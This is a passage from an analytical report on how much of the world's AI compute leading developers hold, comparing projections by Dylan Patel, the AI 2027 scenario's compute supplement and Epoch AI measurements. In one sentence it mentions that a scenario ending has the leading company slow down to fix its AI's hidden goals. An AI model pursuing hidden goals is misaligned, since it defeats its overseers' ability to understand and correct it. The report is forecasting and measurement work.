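OpenAI's spending plans also extend well beyond 2026. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation showing about $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February the company had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, although the two figures may not cover the same things. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, 94% of the larger total would come after that year.

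In August, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy, according to Deutscher (2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). That is more than five times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. In November, Dina (2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*) reported a smaller contract with the cloud company TensorWave, covering 457 MW of AMD chips over six years. Adding such deals to a developer's current capacity would greatly exaggerate its share, especially if the world total included only chips already running.

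### Patel's projection

In the August interview, Patel said that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected them to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027, reaching half by the end of that year. Towards the end of 2028, he expected them to control most of the world's "usable flops". He suggested that the world might add 30 GW in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and roughly 70 GW in 2028.

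The power figures don't quite support a third for 2026. The labs had about 3.3 GW together at the end of 2025, and if each ends 2026 with 5 GW, they will have 10 GW:

(10 − 3.3) ÷ 30 ≈ 22%

That is much closer to a fifth than to a third. Later in the interview, Patel lowered his figure to about 30%, which would require the labs to add 9 GW and end the year with just over 6 GW each. This is possible, since he said only that they would be "above 5" and that their compute would grow three- to fourfold. Fourfold growth in power would give them about 13 GW combined.

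The gap may also come from mixing the power of whole sites with the power of their computing equipment (IT power). The Louisiana campus draws 330 megawatts to provide 245 megawatts of IT power. If Patel's 30 GW is for whole sites, the same ratio would make it about 22 GW of IT power, and the labs' extra 6.7 GW would be 30% of the total. Epoch AI's chip data also suggest a figure below 30 GW. At Epoch's growth rates, the world's running compute would rise by about 26 million H100e in 2026, which would take around 21 GW if every new chip were as efficient as a Blackwell. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because many new chips are less efficient.

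Differences in what counts as a lab's compute might explain some of the gap too. Patel counts the chips that Amazon uses to sell access to Claude as Anthropic's, which would explain part of the gap only if the 5 GW figures exclude those chips. More efficient chips don't explain much, because the rest of the world is also installing them. A share of about 30% for the labs looks plausible for 2026, though it could be closer to 20%.

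The projection for 2028 would require a much larger change. The next table uses Patel's figures for the world, with the labs at 30% in 2026 and 45% in 2027. It starts from the rough estimate of 17 GW of IT power worldwide at the end of 2025.

| Year | World adds (GW) | Labs' part of new power | Labs' total at year-end (GW) | Labs' share of all power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | – | – | 3.3 | 19% |
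| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 12.3 | 26% |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 34.8 | 36% |
| 2028 | 70 | 70% needed | 83.8 | 50% |

The labs would have to take about 70% of the power added in 2028 to reach half of all power by the end of that year. If they took half of the added power, they would have about 42% of the total.

However, Patel's claim is about usable computing power, and newer chips provide more of it per watt. He says the latest chips deliver three to five times as much performance per watt as the previous generation. Measured by peak 8-bit speed, a Blackwell system provides only about 1.75 times as much compute per watt as a Hopper system, so Patel may have had inference performance in mind. If each year's chips delivered twice as much compute per watt as the previous year's, the labs would need about 55% of the additions in 2028.

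The two labs can reach a combined majority of the world's compute only if they take more than half of the new compute in some year, so Patel's forecast depends on their share of new compute continuing to rise after 2027. Even if he is right, each lab would have only about a quarter of the world's total.

### Growing faster than the world

Epoch AI reaches a similar picture with a simpler calculation, the illustration in which two labs start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world. For example, their compute might quadruple each year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is:

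share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

It reaches 40% after about 2.4 years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 years and about 80%.

Small changes in growth rates greatly affect how quickly the labs' share of world compute doubles. World compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, rather than threefold. If it keeps growing at that rate, the labs' share would double in 1.6 years if they kept quadrupling their compute each year, but in almost five years if they tripled it. There are too few years of data to tell which is closer to the long-run trend.

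Chip supply limits how fast the labs' total compute can grow. Chip factories need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on Zeiss for mirrors, and Patel expects output to reach only about 100 of the most advanced machines a year by 2030. The labs can still increase their share of compute during a shortage, but they have to outbid other buyers instead of waiting for the industry to make more chips.

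Outbidding everyone would be expensive. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, almost anyone can rent a rack of chips, run an open-weight model such as Kimi, and earn more than the chips cost. Patel thinks the labs might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the market in 2028. Such prices are conceivable, since Anthropic's revenue has been as high as $50 million per megawatt, but at the top of that range nothing would be left for research, training or profit. Google, Meta and Amazon may also refuse to sell that much capacity because they want it for their own AI work. And if safety concerns or regulation keep the labs from releasing their best models, their revenue per megawatt could stall while competitors catch up.

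Developers have to pay for this compute with revenue or money from investors. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the two labs' combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It finds some signs that growth slowed during the year, but the dates and figures are too uncertain to be sure.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are closer to their financial limits. According to a June finding in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It could become one later. Once the labs have taken most of the available compute,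 quadrupling theirs every year would require the world's AI capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

### An estimate for the end of 2026

Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute stop at the end of 2025, so the following estimate for OpenAI is a new calculation from the figures above. It uses 5.5 GW, the middle of the third-party forecasts, and assumes a one-quarter lag. It also assumes that new chips are as efficient as Blackwells, since Nvidia had only recently begun shipping the next generation.

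World compute running at the end of 2026: 16 million H100e × 2.6 ≈ 42 million

Power that OpenAI adds: 5.5 GW − 1.9 GW = 3.6 GW

Compute that OpenAI adds: 3,600 MW × 1,210 H100e per MW ≈ 4.4 million

OpenAI's total: 1.74 million + 4.4 million ≈ 6.1 million

OpenAI's share: 6.1 million ÷ 42 million ≈ 14.5%

Adding up quarterly sales gives almost the same world total as using the 2.6-fold growth rate. OpenAI would have about 12% of all compute sold by the end of 2026 (about 52 million H100e). Its share of running compute would be under 12% if it had 4.5 GW and over 17% if it had 6.5 GW.

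Google DeepMind could still have more. If Google owns a quarter of the world's compute and DeepMind uses 46% of that, as in the 2025 estimate, DeepMind's share is about 11.5%. But DeepMind could use from about a third to two thirds of Google's compute, which would make its world share 8% to 17%. Allowing for the chance that DeepMind or Anthropic is ahead, the largest developer's share at the end of 2026 is probably about 15%, with a plausible range of 12% to 18%.

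OpenAI's share would have risen by nearly four percentage points since the end of 2025, while its compute grew about 3.5-fold. The growth in compute is much more certain than the rise in share. OpenAI needs about 4.2 GW of IT power at the end of 2026 to keep the 10.9% share it had a year earlier, and all the forecasts are above that. But if the 5 to 6 GW figure covers whole sites and the 1.9 GW figure for 2025 covers only IT power, OpenAI will have only 3.7 to 4.5 GW of IT power, and its share will have hardly changed.

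Anthropic has probably not overtaken OpenAI, although it is catching up. Its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion, while OpenAI would have spent about $14 billion if it was on course for $50 billion over the year. Anthropic's spending was therefore about 72% of OpenAI's, up from 42% in 2025, but about half of Anthropic's spending went on unusually expensive compute. If Anthropic has 4.5 GW at the end of 2026, and gained about 1,100 H100e for each megawatt it added, it would have about 4.6 million H100e, or 11% of the world's running compute. It would need almost 6 GW to match OpenAI's 6.1 million. That is possible under the forecasts, and the chance that Anthropic is ahead at the end of the year is perhaps one in five.

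## What scenario forecasts assign to their leading lab

AI 2027 gives its leading company 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027. The scenario is a story, with dates, of how AI might develop, written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They invented the company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and imagined its rivals as three to nine months behind.

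The 20% figure comes from Dean's supplement on compute, which forecasts the world total and the leading company's share separately. Dean expected world compute to grow about 2.25-fold a year for three years, reaching 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. Over the same period, the leader's share would rise from about 5% to between 15% and 20%. The leader's compute would therefore grow about 3.4-fold a year, or roughly 40-fold over the three years.

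### The world total

Dean splits the growth of world compute into better chips and more chips. For better chips, Dean extends a historical trend from Epoch AI, in which compute per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year, and checks it against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip, in wide use by 2027, to be six times as fast as an H100 with 2.4 times as much silicon. That makes it 2.5 times as fast per unit of area, the same as three years of 1.35-fold growth.

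The number of chips depends mostly on high-bandwidth memory and on TSMC's advanced packaging. Production lines for both had expanded about 2.5-fold in 2024, but the suppliers were talking about only 1.6-fold growth a year from then on. Dean guessed that they would beat this and double their capacity each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer designs are harder to make. The result is about 1.65-fold growth:

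1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.2

Dean expected there to be enough silicon wafers for AI chips through 2027. In 2023, these chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, and Dean expected them to need no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, wafers would start to run short, and growth in chip production would slow to about 1.25-fold a year.

| Year | Produced during the year (million H100e) | World stock at year-end (million H100e) |
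|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 |

The stock includes roughly 2 million H100e from before 2023. Dean assumes that chips last about four years and makes no separate allowance for the time it takes to install them. A share of this total is therefore closer to a share of all compute sold than to a share of compute in operation.

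The world's stock of AI compute grows fastest in 2027, by a factor of 2.5, partly because AI systems in the scenario have begun to help design chips. Their help makes the average new chip 2.4 times as fast for its size as an H100, rather than 2.2 times. The improvement accounts for about 5 million of the 60 million H100e produced in 2027, so the world total depends little on the scenario's more dramatic assumptions.

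### The leader's share

Dean based the starting share on OpenAI, whose reported costs suggested that it rented an average of about 250,000 H100s during 2024. Dean assumed that the number rose steeply over the year to 460,000 by December, or 5.4% of the world total of 8.5 million. Epoch AI later estimated the December number at 386,000.

By Dean's figures, Google was using more compute than OpenAI to develop advanced AI at that point. Google had 21% of the world's AI compute, and Dean thought that about 30% of this went to developing advanced AI, or about 6% of the world total. In AI 2027, the "leading" company is the one with the best AI, and the supplement assumes, as an illustration, that this will be OpenAI in 2027. By the end of the forecast, OpenAI also has the most compute.

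The supplement gives the leader's share for each of the scenario's training runs. The last column below multiplies it by the world total.

| Model in training | Period | World compute (million H100e) | Leader's share | Leader's compute (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 1.6 |
| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 5.3 |
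| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 9.6 |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 14.4 |

These are averages over each period, so 18% for the last five months of 2027 is consistent with 20% at the end of December. The scenario itself puts OpenBrain at 20% in August, slightly earlier than its supplement does.

The leader's share more than doubles between Agent-0 and Agent-2, before AI takes over the company's programming in March 2027, and then rises only another four percentage points by Agent-4. Dean's leader can get ahead of other buyers without superhuman AI, as long as it has investors and customers. In the supplement, its revenue grows from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, when it spends about $100 billion on compute.

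The share matters to the scenario because it limits how large a model OpenBrain can train. For Agent-1, the company puts 40% of its compute into training runs:

18 million H100e × 9% × 40% ≈ 650,000 H100e

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format that Dean uses here. If the chips achieve 30% of that speed for eight months, or about 21 million seconds, the total is:

650,000 × 10^15 × 30% × 21 million ≈ 4 × 10^27 operations

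AI 2027 gives this figure for Agent-1, about 200 times its estimate for GPT-4. A company with half the share would have needed sixteen months for the same training run.

The supplement is slightly inconsistent about how fast the share grows, giving 1.5-fold a year in one passage and 1.4-fold in another. At those rates, a 5% share would grow to about 17% or 14% in three years. Reaching 20% takes almost 1.6-fold growth a year. It also requires the leader, which began with 5% of the stock, to get a little over 20% of all the compute that the world adds from 2025 to 2027.

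The shares differ slightly when measured by electrical power. AI 2027 lists 6 GW for OpenBrain in 2026 out of 38 GW for AI worldwide, or 16%. For December 2027, Dean puts the leading company at around 10 GW out of roughly 60 GW, or about 17%. The power figures are for whole data centres.

Dean's summary gives 15% to 20% to "the largest two or three" companies, which appears to mean each company's share rather than their combined share. A footnote makes this less clear by saying that the figures for the leading company can be read as covering the top one to three. But the sentence in the summary also puts the range at 15 to 20 million H100e and today's equivalent at around 500,000, which was about what OpenAI alone had. The detailed projection for 2027 gives OpenAI 20% by itself and Google another 16%.

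### Who has the other 80%

Dean projects the ownership and use of compute separately. In the projection for the end of 2027, the leading AI company owns 6% of the world's AI compute, having started to build its own data centres in late 2026. Microsoft, Google and Amazon each own 18%, Meta and xAI each own 9%, and China's four largest internet companies together own 8%. Smaller US owners have 9%, and the rest of the world has 5%.

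The users' shares follow partly from these. In the table, "advanced AI" means what Dean calls AGI development, which is work towards artificial general intelligence rather than uses such as advertising and recommendations.

| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 | How Dean reaches the 2027 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | Judgement; 6% in its own data centres, the rest rented |
| Google, advanced AI | 6% | 16% | 90% of the chips it owns |
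| xAI | 2% | 12% | All of the chips it owns |
| China, advanced AI | 2–3% | 12% | 90% of the 13% that China uses |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | Judgement; Amazon builds much of it |
| Meta, advanced AI | 4% | 6% | 80% of the chips it owns |
| Rest of the US | 23% | 11% | Larger buyers crowd it out |
| Rest of the world | 18% | 11% | Larger buyers crowd it out |

xAI's two figures don't match. The supplement says that xAI uses only its own chips and uses all of them, yet it owns 9% of the world's compute and uses 12%. The 12% is probably the mistake. If the table also included Google's, Meta's and China's other uses, the shares would add up to between 103% and 105% with xAI at 12%, and to between 100% and 102% with xAI at 9%. Rounding could hide a point or two, so this is a strong hint and no more.

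The forecast also has smaller errors of the same kind. Meta's 9% should equal 9 million H100e, but the text gives 7.5 million, and the 6% for Meta's advanced AI fits the lower number. The share of China's compute that goes to advanced AI in 2024 is 20% in one place and 40% in another. These errors don't change OpenAI's 20%, but they suggest that a difference of two or three points between labs in this forecast means very little.

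### Data and judgement

The figures for 2024 and 2025 have the most evidence behind them. For 2025, Dean took each large company's announced capital spending, estimated how much of it would go to AI servers, and divided by the cost of an H100e. Microsoft had announced $80 billion:

$80 billion × 70% = $56 billion

$56 billion ÷ $23,000 per H100e ≈ 2.4 million H100e

Even here, the 70% is a guess. Microsoft had put 55% of its spending into AI servers the year before, and Dean raised the percentage for all four big cloud and internet companies in the calculation.

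No such budgets existed for 2027, so the shares for that year rest on arguments about who would want chips and who could pay for them. In the forecast, Meta's share falls because its mostly open models bring in too little revenue to justify building as fast as the others. xAI gains because Elon Musk backs it and its hardware spending reaches about $100 billion. Microsoft expands to serve OpenAI, and Amazon expands to serve Anthropic and its own AI work. The 6% for the leading company's own data centres comes from a calculation that about $90 billion buys 6 million H100e at $15,000 each, Dean's projected cost for 2027. The text gives reasons but no calculation for the other 14 points of OpenAI's share.

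Dean's boldest judgement is that Google will go from using 30% of its AI chips for advanced AI to using 90% in three years. That would leave a tenth for everything else the company runs on them, including the recommendation systems that used most of them in 2024. Dean has Meta going from 30% to 80%, which would also leave little for other uses. If Google stayed at 30%, its advanced AI effort would have about 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2027 instead of 16%.

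OpenAI's 20% share doesn't depend on this assumption, since the freed chips would stay inside Google. Even if Google used every chip it owned for advanced AI, it would have 18%, still less than OpenAI. The assumption does affect how far ahead OpenAI is, and it greatly affects what the US government does next in the scenario.

Dean labels the forecasts of production and distribution "uncertain but informed" and says they are relatively independent of the scenario, but describes the leader's split of compute between training, experiments and serving customers as only a best guess. AI 2027 considers its forecast much better grounded before the end of 2026 than after. The 14% for Agent-2 falls mostly within that earlier period, but the 20% does not. The supplement gives no probability that the leader's share will fall between 15% and 20%.

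### From 20% to 50%

In AI 2027, China is two months behind the US in August 2027, and the White House draws up a plan in case America's lead is threatened. It would use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to take the data centres of OpenBrain's US competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, would have 10%.

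The scenario then splits into two endings. In the one where OpenBrain slows down to fix its AI's hidden goals, the president carries out a version of the plan in November. The government effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing US companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. The companies' leaders accept this in return for concessions, including a place in the combined project. OpenBrain ends up with five times as much compute as its Chinese rival, up from twice as much.

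Dean's table makes it possible to check the size of the transfer. At the end of 2027, the other US labs have:

Google 16 + xAI 12 + Anthropic 11 + Meta 6 = 45 points

The government has to take two thirds of the compute the other labs use to raise OpenBrain's share by 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%. If xAI's share is 9%, it has to take just over 70%. Both figures fit the scenario's word "most". The table names only four US competitors, but the scenario has five, so the fifth competitor's share would have to come out of the 11% that Dean leaves for the rest of the US.

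The government might also take chips that Google and Meta use for other purposes. AI 2027 gives US companies 70% of the world's compute, which is about the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and all of Google and Meta in Dean's table. By that count, the competitors have 50% of the world's compute, and the government takes 60% of that under the plan.

If Google and Meta still used only 30% of their chips for advanced AI, instead of the 90% expected for Google, the other four labs would have about 31 points among them. The government would then need practically everything they had, or it would have to take chips away from search, advertising and social media. A jump to 50% that leaves the other labs with something looks feasible because Dean expects the big internet companies to put far more of their chips into advanced AI.

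The transfer would move 24 million H100e, which is 30% of the 80 million that Dean expects in late 2027 and more than all the AI chips that makers had sold by the end of 2025. The leader's share can rise by 30 points in weeks because the chips stay where they are and a different company gets to use them, as when Anthropic rented Colossus 1. Dean forecasts that ordinary commercial growth would raise the leader's share by only 15 points in three years.

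The 50% figure describes what a government could do by force, or by a deal backed by force, rather than what a company could achieve in the market. It appears in only one of the scenario's two endings.

### Later work by the same group

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since updated its forecasts several times, mainly those of when AI will reach certain abilities. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then improved the method for estimating how much effective compute (hardware adjusted for better algorithms) that automation would require. The estimate is now based on how much AI speeds up programmers, with revenue as another possible guide.

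A model like this needs an assumption about how fast a lab's compute grows, because that affects how quickly its research advances, but it doesn't need one about the lab's share of the world total. An AI company with 10 million H100e can run the same experiments whether the world has 50 million or 100 million. The share matters only for estimating who else could catch up, or how much more compute the company could rent or seize.

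In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) brought the dates forward again, forecasting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The most important evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, a level that the AI 2027 scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Anthropic, the lab making this rapid progress, probably has a smaller share of compute than OpenAI.

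In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, but that the best US companies were within two months of each other.

AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Any compute shares in it would be a proposal about who should have compute, so they can't be compared with Dean's 20% as a forecast.

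### Countries and training runs

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a 2026 scenario about Europe's place in AI, draws heavily on Dean's work but gives shares by region rather than by lab. It projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to around 370 GW by 2031. By then the US has a little under 70%, China about 15%, Europe just over 5%, and other countries 11%. In an alternative scenario where Europe invests much more, Europe has 15%, and most of the increase comes out of the US share.

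An earlier draft of that forecast also quoted a regional split from the AI Futures Project, which put 87% of AI compute in the US and 11% in China in 2026, with China's share approaching 16% by the end of the decade. The Europe 2031 forecasters thought this left too little for the rest of the world.

Neither split gives a share for any one developer. Regional figures only set an upper limit on a developer's share, and a very high one, because the US share covers every American cloud company, bank and start-up as well as the labs. The regional shares also depend on the unit. China has 11.5% of AI compute when Europe 2031 measures it in gigawatts but only around 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

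Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) forecasts the size of the largest training cluster, which reaches about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. A cluster is only part of its developer's compute, which may include several clusters. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff (2023) uses the fraction of the world's compute that goes into the largest single training run, rather than the fraction that one developer has. In Dean's forecast, when the leader has 14% of the world's compute, it uses 36% of that for training, or about 5% of the world's total. Another lab could divide its compute differently, so there's no reliable way to convert Davidson's fraction into a developer's share.

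That leaves few alternatives to Dean's number. The nearest is Dylan Patel's projection for late 2028, which covers OpenAI and Anthropic together and weights newer chips more heavily than H100e do. AI 2027's summary also gives a vaguer figure, comparing China's main data-centre zone in 2026, which has 10% of the world's compute, to "a single top U.S. AI lab". That 10% is lower than the 14% in the supplement, but a top lab may not be the leading one.

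| Forecast | Published | What the figure describes | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2023 | Largest single training run | No developer's share |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Power of the largest training cluster | No developer's share |
| Dean | April 2025 | Leading company's use, April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% |
| Dean | April 2025 | Leading company's use, end of 2027 | 15–20%; 20% if it is OpenAI |
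| AI 2027, summary | April 2025 | A single top US lab, 2026 | About 10% |
| AI 2027, main story | April 2025 | Leading company's use, August 2027 | 20% |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | April 2025 | The same company after the government's transfer, November 2027 | 50% |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | Regions' shares of AI power, 2031 | US just under 70%, China about 15%; no developer's share |
| Patel | August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic together, late 2028 | More than half of "usable flops" |
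| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Dates when AI reaches certain abilities | Main results are dates, not shares |

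## How the forecasts compare with the measurements

Dean's forecast for 2025, published that April, was close. It put the leading company's share of the world's AI compute at 9%, or about 1.6 million H100e, around the end of the year. OpenAI ended the year with about 1.74 million H100e, or 8.7% of all the compute sold. Some of that accuracy was luck, though, and it is weaker evidence for the 2027 forecast of 15% to 20% than it seems.

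### Which chips count

Dean converts chips to H100e using total processing performance (TPP), which is speed times the number of bits, while Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed alone. The two methods usually agree, and Google's seventh-generation TPU is worth about 2.3 H100e under both.

The methods can give different values for a chip whose 16-bit speed is more than half its 8-bit speed. According to press reports, Cambricon's Siyuan 590 performs 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 345 trillion at 16 bits. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit figure, which makes the chip worth 0.26 H100e, while its TPP at 16 bits would give 0.35. But Cambricon sold only about 110,000 of these chips in 2025, so the choice of method changes the world total by around 10,000 H100e.

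The bigger difference is over weak chips. Dean leaves out anything with a TPP below 4,000. Nvidia's H20, a Hopper chip heavily slowed down for the Chinese market, has a TPP of only 2,368, but Epoch AI includes it, at about 0.15 H100e each. Google's TPU v5e and Amazon's first-generation chips also fall below the threshold. In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data, these weak chips add up to about 0.8 million H100e by the end of 2024, or 11% of the total, and 0.9 million by the end of 2025, or less than 5%.

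Dean may not have applied the threshold strictly. The supplement's estimate for 2024 includes chips that Meta and Microsoft designed for themselves, and most of Meta's had only a small fraction of an H100's power. The comparison below therefore includes the weak chips. Excluding them would make the forecast for 2025 look a little better and the starting estimate for 2024 look worse.

The fairest comparison is with compute sold, which is closest to the forecast's world total. OpenAI's share of running compute at the end of 2025 was 10.9% with a one-quarter lag (9% to 15% across all lags). By that measure, the forecast of 9% was probably about two points too low.

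### Averages and year-end values

Dates can mislead as easily as units. Dean gives the leading company an average of 1 million H100e during 2025, while Epoch AI's 1.74 million is for the end of December. Setting one against the other would make the forecast look more than 40% too low. If OpenAI's compute grew smoothly from 0.39 million to 1.74 million, its average for the year was:

(1.74 − 0.39) ÷ ln(1.74 ÷ 0.39) ≈ 0.9 million H100e

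So the forecast average was about 10% too high.

The 9% share is also an average. It covers July 2025 to February 2026, when OpenBrain trains Agent-1, and the midpoint is the beginning of November. If OpenAI's compute grew smoothly, it averaged about 1.4 million H100e over those months. The supplement gives no separate figure for the leader at the end of December 2025, but applying its growth rate of 3.4-fold a year to the December 2024 figure of 460,000 gives about 1.6 million.

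In the table, the amounts are in millions of H100e and the estimated world totals are for compute sold.

| Date or period | World, forecast | World, estimated | Leader, forecast | OpenAI, estimated | Share, forecast | Share, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 5.4% | 5.8% |
| Average, July 2025 to February 2026 | 18 | 17.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 9% | 8% |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 | 1.6 | 1.74 | 9% | 8.7% |

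Only the last two rows test a forecast, because 2024 was over when the supplement came out. The test is not very demanding, since OpenAI's 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e is 6% to 11% of the compute sold, and a forecast of 7% or 10% would also have passed. A forecast of no change would have done worse, because if OpenAI had kept its end-of-2024 share of 5.8%, it would have finished 2025 with 1.16 million H100e, just below the interval. This is some evidence for Dean's view that the leader's share would rise, although the estimates from OpenAI's cloud bills show a much smaller rise.

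The forecasts and the measurements aren't entirely independent either. Dean used several of Epoch AI's earlier results, and Epoch AI thanks Dean for feedback on its May 2026 analysis. But the most important input for 2025, OpenAI's power capacity, came from OpenAI.

### A correct share from incorrect parts

Dean's forecast of the world total for the end of 2024 was 27% higher than the later estimate, and the forecast for OpenAI was 19% higher. For the end of 2025, both forecasts were around a tenth too low. Because both errors went in the same direction each year, they mostly cancelled out in OpenAI's share of the total.

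The growth rates were further off. World compute tripled in 2025, but Dean expected it to grow 2.1-fold. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold, against a forecast of 3.4-fold. Suppose that the supplement had started from the right amounts for 2024 and kept its growth rates:

World: 6.7 million × 2.1 ≈ 14 million H100e

Leader: 0.39 million × 3.4 ≈ 1.3 million H100e

Share: 1.3 ÷ 14 ≈ 9%

The forecasts of both amounts were close to the measurements because an overestimate of the starting stock offset an underestimate of growth. Without that overestimate, both amounts would have been more than 20% too low, though the share would still have been right.

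Most of the overestimate came from overcounting old chips. Dean put 2024 production at 5 million H100e, about 3 million from Nvidia and 2 million from everyone else. This is close to the total from Epoch AI's quarterly figures, 5.3 million, of which 3.3 million came from Nvidia. But the supplement puts the world's stock at the end of 2023 at 4 million H100e, compared with 1.6 million in Epoch AI's data. Half of the 4 million is the assumed stock from before 2023. That is equivalent to more than 6 million A100s, Nvidia's best chip at the time, and Nvidia sold only about 700,000 of those in 2022. Epoch AI's count is certainly missing some early chips, especially Google's, but probably far too few to explain the difference.

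The accuracy of the 2025 forecasts varied widely by company. Adding Dean's expected purchases to each company's starting stock gives xAI about 1.5 million H100e at the end of the year, nearly three times the 0.55 million it probably owned. The xAI forecast was based on an announcement that the company would spend around $30 billion on AI servers, and the error shows that such announcements can be an unreliable guide to how many chips are in place. The same method gives Google about 4 million, a fifth less than the later estimate, and Meta 2.7 million, which is somewhat too high. Dean expected Amazon to gain 2.2 million during 2025, about as much as it owned in total by December.

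The forecast of the leader's costs was more accurate. One of the supplement's tables shows the leading company spending $16 billion on compute in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year. For 2026, the table shows $40 billion, less than the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend.

### The forecasters' own grades

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, though compute growth was mostly on pace.

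Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute, so the overall score depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally raises the mean score to 75% and the median to 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because it sees compute as less central to the pace of AI progress and thinks the harder question is what abilities a given amount of compute will produce. That seems right for judging the whole scenario, but the lower overall score is mostly irrelevant to the compute forecast because it also reflects slow progress on a coding benchmark and a smaller boost to AI research than the scenario had assumed.

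The group graded the forecasts before Epoch AI published its estimates of developers' compute, and those estimates support the grade for compute. They also suggest that the "on pace" grade does not show the offsetting errors described above. Revenue helps explain why the leader kept up with the scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

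The largest training run may have been an exception. The AI Futures Project was extremely unsure, but its best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. In the scenario, training Agent-1 takes about four times as much computation as training Agent-0, which finishes in May 2025.

If that guess is right, the reason may be how labs use their chips. Dean assumed that in 2024 OpenAI spent 40% of its compute on training runs and 4% on research experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took more of OpenAI's compute that year than final training runs did. The two splits use different categories, since Dean counts generating training data separately, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. A lab can therefore have the share of compute that AI 2027 predicted without producing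 the training runs that AI 2027 derived from that share.

### What the forecast missed

The AI Futures Project judged that the top US companies were zero to two months apart, compared with three to nine months in AI 2027. Compute was close as well, with OpenAI only narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, if at all. Anthropic stayed close in model quality with about two thirds of OpenAI's compute.

In the scenario, OpenBrain's compute helps it stay ahead in research. In 2025 the largest developer had roughly the predicted share of world AI compute but not the predicted lead, which weakens the link between compute share and the scenario's account of events.

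The forecast also assumed that xAI would use all of its own chips, but SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has made deals to rent chips to competitors. Besides renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, it agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, Epoch AI reports. These are probably Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. Reflection AI, a start-up that develops models, has a smaller deal for $150 million a month. Dean expected labs to rent most of their compute, but from cloud companies rather than from each other. Rentals between labs can shift a percentage point of the world's compute from one developer to another in weeks, which makes any one developer's share harder to forecast.

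Google's cloud business causes a similar problem. The forecast assumes that Google gives 90% of its chips to its own advanced AI work, which it can't do unless it gives up most of its business renting chips to outside customers. If DeepMind still used 46% of Google's chips in 2027, and Google owned 18% of the world's compute as forecast, DeepMind would have about 8% of the world total instead of 16%.

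### What 2027 would take

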